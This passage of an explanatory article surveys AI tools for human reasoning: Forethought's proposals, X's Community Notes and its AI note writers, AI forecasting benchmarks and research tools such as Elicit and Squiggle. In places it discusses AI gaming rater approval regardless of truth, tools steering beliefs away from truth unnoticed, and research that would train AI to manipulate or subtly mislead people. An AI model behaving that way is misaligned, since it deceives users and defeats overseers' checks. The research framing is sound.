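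Forethought estimates the cost of rhetoric highlighting. Someone who spends two minutes on a page reads 30 pages an hour, or 600 sentences at 20 sentences a page. If the software calls an AI model five times per sentence and each call uses 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), an hour's reading takes 3,000 calls and 3 million tokens. Forethought puts the price at from $1 to hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. Elsewhere, it assumes 1 to 10 cents per thousand tokens for high-quality models, which would make the hour cost $30 to $300.

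Few people would pay that to read the news. But the software needs to analyse each text only once. If 10,000 people read the same 30 pages, even $300 comes to 3 cents each. The software could also skim each page in a single call and fully analyse only the most doubtful tenth of the sentences, which would cut token use by almost 90%.

Getting people to use such tools is harder, since most won't go looking for them. Forethought suggests building them into existing platforms, or selling them to journalists and other experts whose work reaches everyone else. Its larger hope is that the tools will change how people behave before anyone checks. In what it calls a low-honesty equilibrium, lying is so common that nobody bothers to punish it, so liars benefit. If checking became easy, lies would more often hurt the liar, and society might move to an equilibrium that rewards honesty. Readers would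 have to care about the results for this to happen, though they wouldn't all have to use the tools themselves.

### Community Notes

The first of the five tools already exists on X as Community Notes. In *The Making of Community Notes*, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues say the idea arose in late 2019, when professional fact-checks often took days and many people didn't want a technology or media company deciding what was misleading. A pilot began in January 2021 with 500 volunteers. Contributors write notes on posts, other contributors rate them, and X displays a note only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

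The algorithm that decides this treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

A simplified case shows why this beats counting votes. It ignores the first two terms, gives left-leaning raters a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1, and counts "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. If 90 right-leaning raters like a note and 10 left-leaning raters dislike it, the note has 90% approval, but the formula fits the ratings exactly with a helpfulness of only 0.5 and a slant of 0.5. A second note that 80% of each side likes scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0 for slant, so it ranks higher. The early pilot simply required 84% approval, so it would have accepted the first note and rejected the second.

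The real algorithm infers viewpoints from how people rated earlier notes and marks down notes with few ratings. Its main drawback is that when the two sides can't agree on any note, readers see none, even if one of the notes is correct.

X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. It followed the division of labour proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), in which both people and AI write notes but only people rate them. Some of the early work came from people close to AI safety. In *World's First AI Community Note*, Young credits Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Foundation with funding an AI that wrote the first AI-written note to win public approval.

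AI then took over much of the writing. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports that AI wrote about 11% of helpful notes in December 2025 and 18% in early January. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May. By June a single system, the Community Writer, wrote 52%. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who built it for X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the daily number of helpful notes from all writers has risen 86% since AI began writing notes.

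The Community Writer is highly selective. Its largest feed contained 682,889 posts over 28 days in June. One model kept the 17% most likely to earn a helpful note, other models drafted notes for about two-thirds of those, and notes on 8,981 posts passed a series of filters. The system's notes became visible on 946 of these posts.

Whether AI notes are better than human ones depends on the comparison. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that 18.0% of AI notes reached visible status over seven months, more than double the human rate. But AI writers can pick posts on which notes are more likely to succeed. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared 1,614 notes by the researchers' own AI with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, and found that 13% of the AI notes became visible, compared with 18% of the human notes. The AI usually wrote later, because X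 released posts to it only after enough users had flagged them, and late notes collect fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. Raters on the left, right and centre also tended to prefer the AI notes.

These studies measure whether raters approve of the notes, not whether the notes are accurate. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but it predates the AI writers. One of the Community Writer's models has since been trained on what raters found helpful, and the system deletes notes that early ratings suggest will fail. The system could therefore learn to please raters regardless of truth, although the raters come from opposing camps and can check the sources.

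The arrangement also depends on volunteers. Indicator describes research that found fewer notes, ratings and contributors in the three months after X launched its chatbot Grok, though the timing doesn't prove that Grok was the cause. The system was designed for people who didn't want a technology company judging the truth, but most of its visible notes now come from software that the company's own team wrote. Volunteers still have the final say, but they can only judge the notes that someone has chosen to write.

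### Will the market build them, and what else would they speed up?

Forethought accepts that companies will eventually build most valuable tools without encouragement. It still sees value in building them sooner, and in choosing tools that few customers will pay for or work that AI will be slow to automate, such as studies with human participants. Community Notes gives some support to the objection that companies would build the tools anyway. Donors paid for an early AI writer, and in less than a year X's own system was writing most of the visible notes. Any lead the donors bought was short, which fits Forethought's prediction but makes it hard to tell whether their money changed anything.

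Another worry is that better reasoning tools will speed up AI in general. In the appendices, Forethought replies that a negotiation tool has little effect on core AI research, and that where a tool does speed up AI, this should be weighed against its benefits. A commenter on a forum copy of *AI for AI for Epistemics* thinks the problem is more fundamental, because good research consists largely of judging what is known and what follows from it. An AI that reasons better about policy may also reason better about how to build AI, and this is where Finnveden's contrast between understanding and building is weakest. The commenter doubts that the two abilities improve equally, but nobody has measured the ratio.

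These tools could also be used for persuasion. Finnveden likes a proposal by Tom Davidson to train AI to manipulate people in experiments, so that others can learn to recognise its techniques. The experiments would also produce an AI skilled at manipulation and a list of techniques that work. A propagandist could revise a draft until a rhetoric highlighter flagged nothing.

### When the tools themselves mislead

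Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) considers what happens when AI does most of the work of developing these tools. Anyone with enough computing power could then quickly build a strong one, and the main difficulty would become knowing which tools to trust.

One of Forethought's two main concerns is epistemic misalignment, in which tools steer beliefs away from the truth without anyone noticing. This is most likely where there is no independent way to check whether an answer was right. Forecasters eventually learn what happened, but if developers train an AI philosopher on answers that people find clarifying, it may learn to give answers that feel clarifying whether or not they are right. Forethought's most serious example is a civilisation that hands its future to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious, or that mistreats digital minds that are conscious.

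The other fear is trust lock-in, in which a tool stays dominant without deserving to because wide use and trust reinforce each other. This could happen without a plot if a mediocre fact-checker were released first, gained users, and recommended itself over better rivals. *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in*, speculative fiction from outside Forethought, imagines AI helping people to preserve false beliefs indefinitely.

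Forethought wants tools that outsiders can audit and developers whose incentives match the public interest. Organisations that can't afford to build the best tools could test other people's. Forethought also wants trustworthy groups to enter early, since some tool will get the first-mover advantage. These measures address trust lock-in better than epistemic misalignment. An audit can reveal that a fact-checker favours its owner, but where nobody knows the right answer, an auditor who reads a complete record of the AI's reasoning may be persuaded of the same mistake. Forethought calls for research on this problem and admits that it has no clear picture of the solution.

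Another commenter, evidently the computer engineer Wei Dai, whose work the article cites, thinks high confidence would require solving metaphilosophy, which means understanding what philosophy is and how it makes progress. A co-author replied that the aim was to improve the odds, that some luck would still be necessary, and that a solution might not help if people didn't care about doing philosophy well. Dai then asked for a sentence or two on how much risk would remain, in case the head of an AI company concluded that the problem was easy. The co-author thought readers would not expect a list of helpful measures to be a complete solution. Dai's request seems reasonable, since the addition would be short and few readers know the subject well enough to judge the remaining risk themselves.

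A reader of Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* raised a more basic difficulty in a comment on Forethought's newsletter. Noise and convincing fakes may lead people to give up looking for the truth, much as in the "epistemic babble" of the 2020 workshops. A provenance tracer would make the search easier only for people who still wanted to find the truth.

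## AI forecasting systems, Elicit and other tools in use

Forecasting is the leading example of AI for epistemics because developers can eventually check forecasts against what happened. They can therefore score a system, change it and score it again.

Suppose a system gives an 80% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates next month. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the bank cuts and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 in both cases, so the 80% forecast does better by 0.21 if the bank cuts and worse by 0.39 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 80% can expect a score of 0.16 from forecasting 80% (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64), but a worse score of 0.20 from exaggerating to 100%.

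### How a system makes a forecast

The forecasting website Metaculus runs simple bots that show the main steps of AI forecasting. *FutureEval Spring Results* explains that each bot searches the internet for news about the question and gives what it finds to a language model, with a prompt of about 30 lines. In the prompt, Metaculus asks the model to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer could turn out to be yes or no. It also tells the model that good forecasters lean towards the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. The model then outputs a probability. The bot repeats this five times and submits a combined forecast, which Metaculus scores when the answer is known.

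A common way to combine forecasts is to take the median. If five runs give 10%, 12%, 15%, 18% and 60%, the median is 15%, whereas the 60% forecast raises the average to 23%.

Halawi, Zhang, Yueh-Han and Steinhardt built an early system of this kind in 2024 and trained their model on reasoning that had led to good forecasts. Newer systems do more research. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for each, discards outdated or irrelevant results, and has several models forecast. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

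More elaborate bots now seem to forecast better than simple ones. In spring 2025 one of Metaculus's simple bots came second out of 96, but in spring 2026 the best of them came 18th out of 173. Adding more bots to a team doesn't always help, though. In summer 2026 a team of the ten best bots nearly matched professional forecasters, while a team of all 274 did much worse.

### How AI compares with people

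On 1 December, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten Metaculus Pros, people Metaculus selects for their excellent forecasting records, had narrowly beaten the ten best bots. The gap was so small that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 93% of the time.

Metaculus compares the two teams with a logarithmic score. For a question whose answer turns out to be yes, the score is 100 × ln(bots' probability of yes ÷ Pros' probability of yes). A score of zero means the teams did equally well. Undoing the logarithm shows how much less probability the bots typically gave to what happened.

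| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the true outcome, relative to Pros' |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The spring 2026 tournament had 297 scored questions on subjects from elections to Tesla's deliveries, and the Pros answered 99 of them. They had three days for each question, and the bots couldn't see their answers. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numeric questions and behind on the rest, though the samples were small. Individual Pros also remain hard to beat. In the summer, four of the ten finished above every bot.

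The other main test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The rest are market questions, which come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability.

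The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above them on market questions. In August, the market scores were 76.6 for Cassi and 75.6 for the superforecasters. These scores equal 100 × (1 − √B), where B is a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty, so a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always answers 50% gets about 50.

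AI systems quickly caught up with the best human forecasters. In *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, expert forecasters beat the best model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute extended the trend and expected parity in late 2026, but AI reached it slightly earlier.

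Startups build many of the leading systems. FutureSearch's bot came 41st in the spring Metaculus tournament, which ranks entrants by total points, but it answered only 51 questions. Its average score would have put it in the top five, although Metaculus warns that with so few questions this could be luck. Bots also compete directly with people in the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August 2026. De Neufville works with Preseen, which makes one of the competing systems.

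### What weakens the results

Researchers can test a system on past events without waiting for answers, but information about the outcome may leak into the test. The model may have read about the event in training, or a search may return an old article that its publisher updated after the event. Several papers claimed, based on such tests, that AI had beaten superforecasters. Metaculus did not accept these papers as conclusive in *AI forecasting in 2026*, noting that many acknowledge leakage problems.

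Halawi and colleagues dealt with this by letting their system search only a few websites with reliable dates, which excluded most of the web. Other researchers save a large set of web pages when they write each question and let the system search only those. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid the problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet.

ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question, so a system could do quite well by copying it. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, calculated in *The Copier Line* that this would score about 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown. None demonstrably beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. The benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so nearly all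 their apparent skill came from the market price, and they would have scored higher by copying it exactly.

The superforecasters also saw the market prices, so the comparison with Cassi is fair in that respect. But it measures how much each added to a good forecast that others had already made. On a question with no market, a government or company would have no such forecast to start from.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the human baseline used in the comparison. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but some of its points are sound. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. The institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus result probably deserves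 more weight because its Pros answered the same questions as the bots, in the same period, and could talk to each other.

Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices. Before a cut in September 2025, superforecasters gave it a 100% probability, while the market price implied a probability in the low 90s. The superforecasters' forecast was only slightly better, since their Brier score was 0 and a market at 92% would have scored 0.0064. If the cut hadn't come, the superforecasters would have scored 1, the worst possible.

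Both benchmarks also mainly test short-term forecasting. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest horizons. In the spring Metaculus tournament, every question had an answer within about five months.

### From tomorrow's news to the next decade

In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden proposes different methods for different forecasting horizons. For the next day's news, some AIs could write questions, others forecast the answers, and others score the forecasts against the next day's paper. This would produce enough data for a system to learn patterns that nobody could put into words.

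Events one to twelve months away would provide less data. For these, Finnveden suggests having systems try different ways of reasoning, finding out which ones produce the best forecasts, and teaching those to later models. For events more than a year away, he expects no outcomes to train on, so people would have to judge the reasoning itself.

Finnveden would use medium-range questions to learn how to do this. People would need to be able to understand the lessons, such as "arguments from analogy tend to work badly". If a 100,000-word prompt works for unknown reasons, nobody has grounds to expect it to work for ten-year forecasts. He would also have some researchers make an AI as subtly misleading as possible. If its advice led people to make terrible forecasts about the next six months, they should assume that an AI with its own aims could also mislead them about the next decade.

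Forecasters who do well on short-range questions can learn habits that don't suit long-range ones. Metaculus's prompt advises leaning towards the status quo, which suits questions that close within months. In spring 2026, two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions resolved to no. But over 20 years, a forecaster who expects little to change will miss most of the important changes.

Developers could test long-range forecasting methods by training a model only on text from before, say, 1996 and asking it about the following 30 years. But old text is scarce. Developers could use today's models to generate more in the style of the period, but those models were trained on later text and might include hints of later events.

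Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. AI did solve one, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.9025. One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since about one in 20 events given a 5% chance should happen, but repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence. Some experts still doubt that AI is a special case.

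Policy questions raise a further difficulty because they are about what would happen if someone acted. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. For example, if cities hire more police when crime is rising, a forecaster could correctly predict more crime in cities that hire police, even though hiring police reduces crime.

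The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to measure whether AI can tell cause from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what difference the decision made. The real world is harder to predict than a game, but Alexander thinks the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions might be similar in both.

### Will anyone use the forecasts?

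Human forecasting tournaments have existed for years without becoming standard practice in governments or companies. Finnveden guesses that forecasting methods are useful, but not useful enough for an outsider who has mastered them to outcompete an experienced professional, so they can spread only as fast as professions change their habits. He expects AI to be adopted more easily because people already measure AI with numbers, and because AI will eventually have so many other advantages over human experts that employers will want to switch.

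Cost is another reason for optimism. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and thousands of dollars, while prediction markets cover few of the questions a particular organisation cares about. An AI can answer almost any question at once. But a minister may ignore a forecast she already has because a published number could later show she had been warned, and a cheaper or faster forecast doesn't change that. Alexander says that politicians are hard to convince, and expects people who work on AI safety to be more willing to use forecasts in grants and policy.

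Good Judgment uses AI for tasks ranging from writing questions to writing reports, but keeps people involved in all its client work. It says that language models have not matched its superforecasters in a small sample of that work. Hobbyists built most of the top bots in the spring Metaculus tournament, which suggests that building a good forecaster is now much easier than finding an institution that will act on its forecasts.

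### Elicit, Squiggle and tools without a scoreboard

Elicit searches for academic papers, summarises them, and fills in tables with details such as each study's sample size. It grew out of Ought, a non-profit that studied how to split hard reasoning into small steps, so that people could check each step even if they couldn't judge the whole answer. In some of Ought's experiments, each participant worked on one piece of a problem without seeing the rest. Elicit became a separate company in 2023.

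This design makes some errors easy to catch, since a user who doubts a sample size can open the paper. Omissions are harder to notice. Suppose there are 20 trials of a drug, and a search tool finds 15 and reports every detail correctly. Checking those 15 will reveal no errors, but if the drug failed in the other five, the user will overestimate how well it works. A test of such a tool should measure both how accurately it reports papers and how many relevant ones it misses.

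Ozzie Gooen's Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) makes tools for numerical estimates. Its programming language, Squiggle, lets a user enter a range instead of a single number. Suppose a user is 90% sure that a fact-checking tool will have 1,000 to 10,000 readers, and 90% sure that it will save each of them 2 to 10 minutes on average. If the two quantities are independent and each follows Squiggle's usual bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the total is about 3,500 to 58,000 minutes. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends would give 2,000 to 100,000, which is too wide because both quantities are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Squiggle does this calculation correctly, but it doesn't check the user's estimates.

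*A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, by Goldhaber and Sourbut, proposes shared records of where claims come from, what evidence supports them and who disputes them. Both work at the Future of Life Foundation, which ran a fellowship on AI for human reasoning in 2025, though they wrote the essay in a personal capacity. They list many overambitious projects of this kind that achieved little, and think the biggest challenge is plausibly getting people to use the tools. They suggest that AI assistants, which are "far less lazy", would consult the records for most people. This might work, but users would have to trust their assistants to report the records fairly.

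Elicit and the funding platform Manifund held a hackathon on AI for epistemics with about 40 participants. The judges considered nine projects, and three winners shared $10,000. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who co-founded Ought and Elicit, told participants they could get a working demo by pasting a project description into a coding tool and typing "please continue" five times. He thought the harder question was "how can we tell if we're actually making things better?"

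Finnveden suggests testing chatbots by having people use one, then asking them questions about related topics and comparing their accuracy with that of people who hadn't used it. If users did systematically worse, the AI might be misleading them even if each of its statements was true. The same test would suit many of these tools, but it requires questions with known answers, so it would work for a tool that summarises drug trials and not for one that gives advice on ethics.
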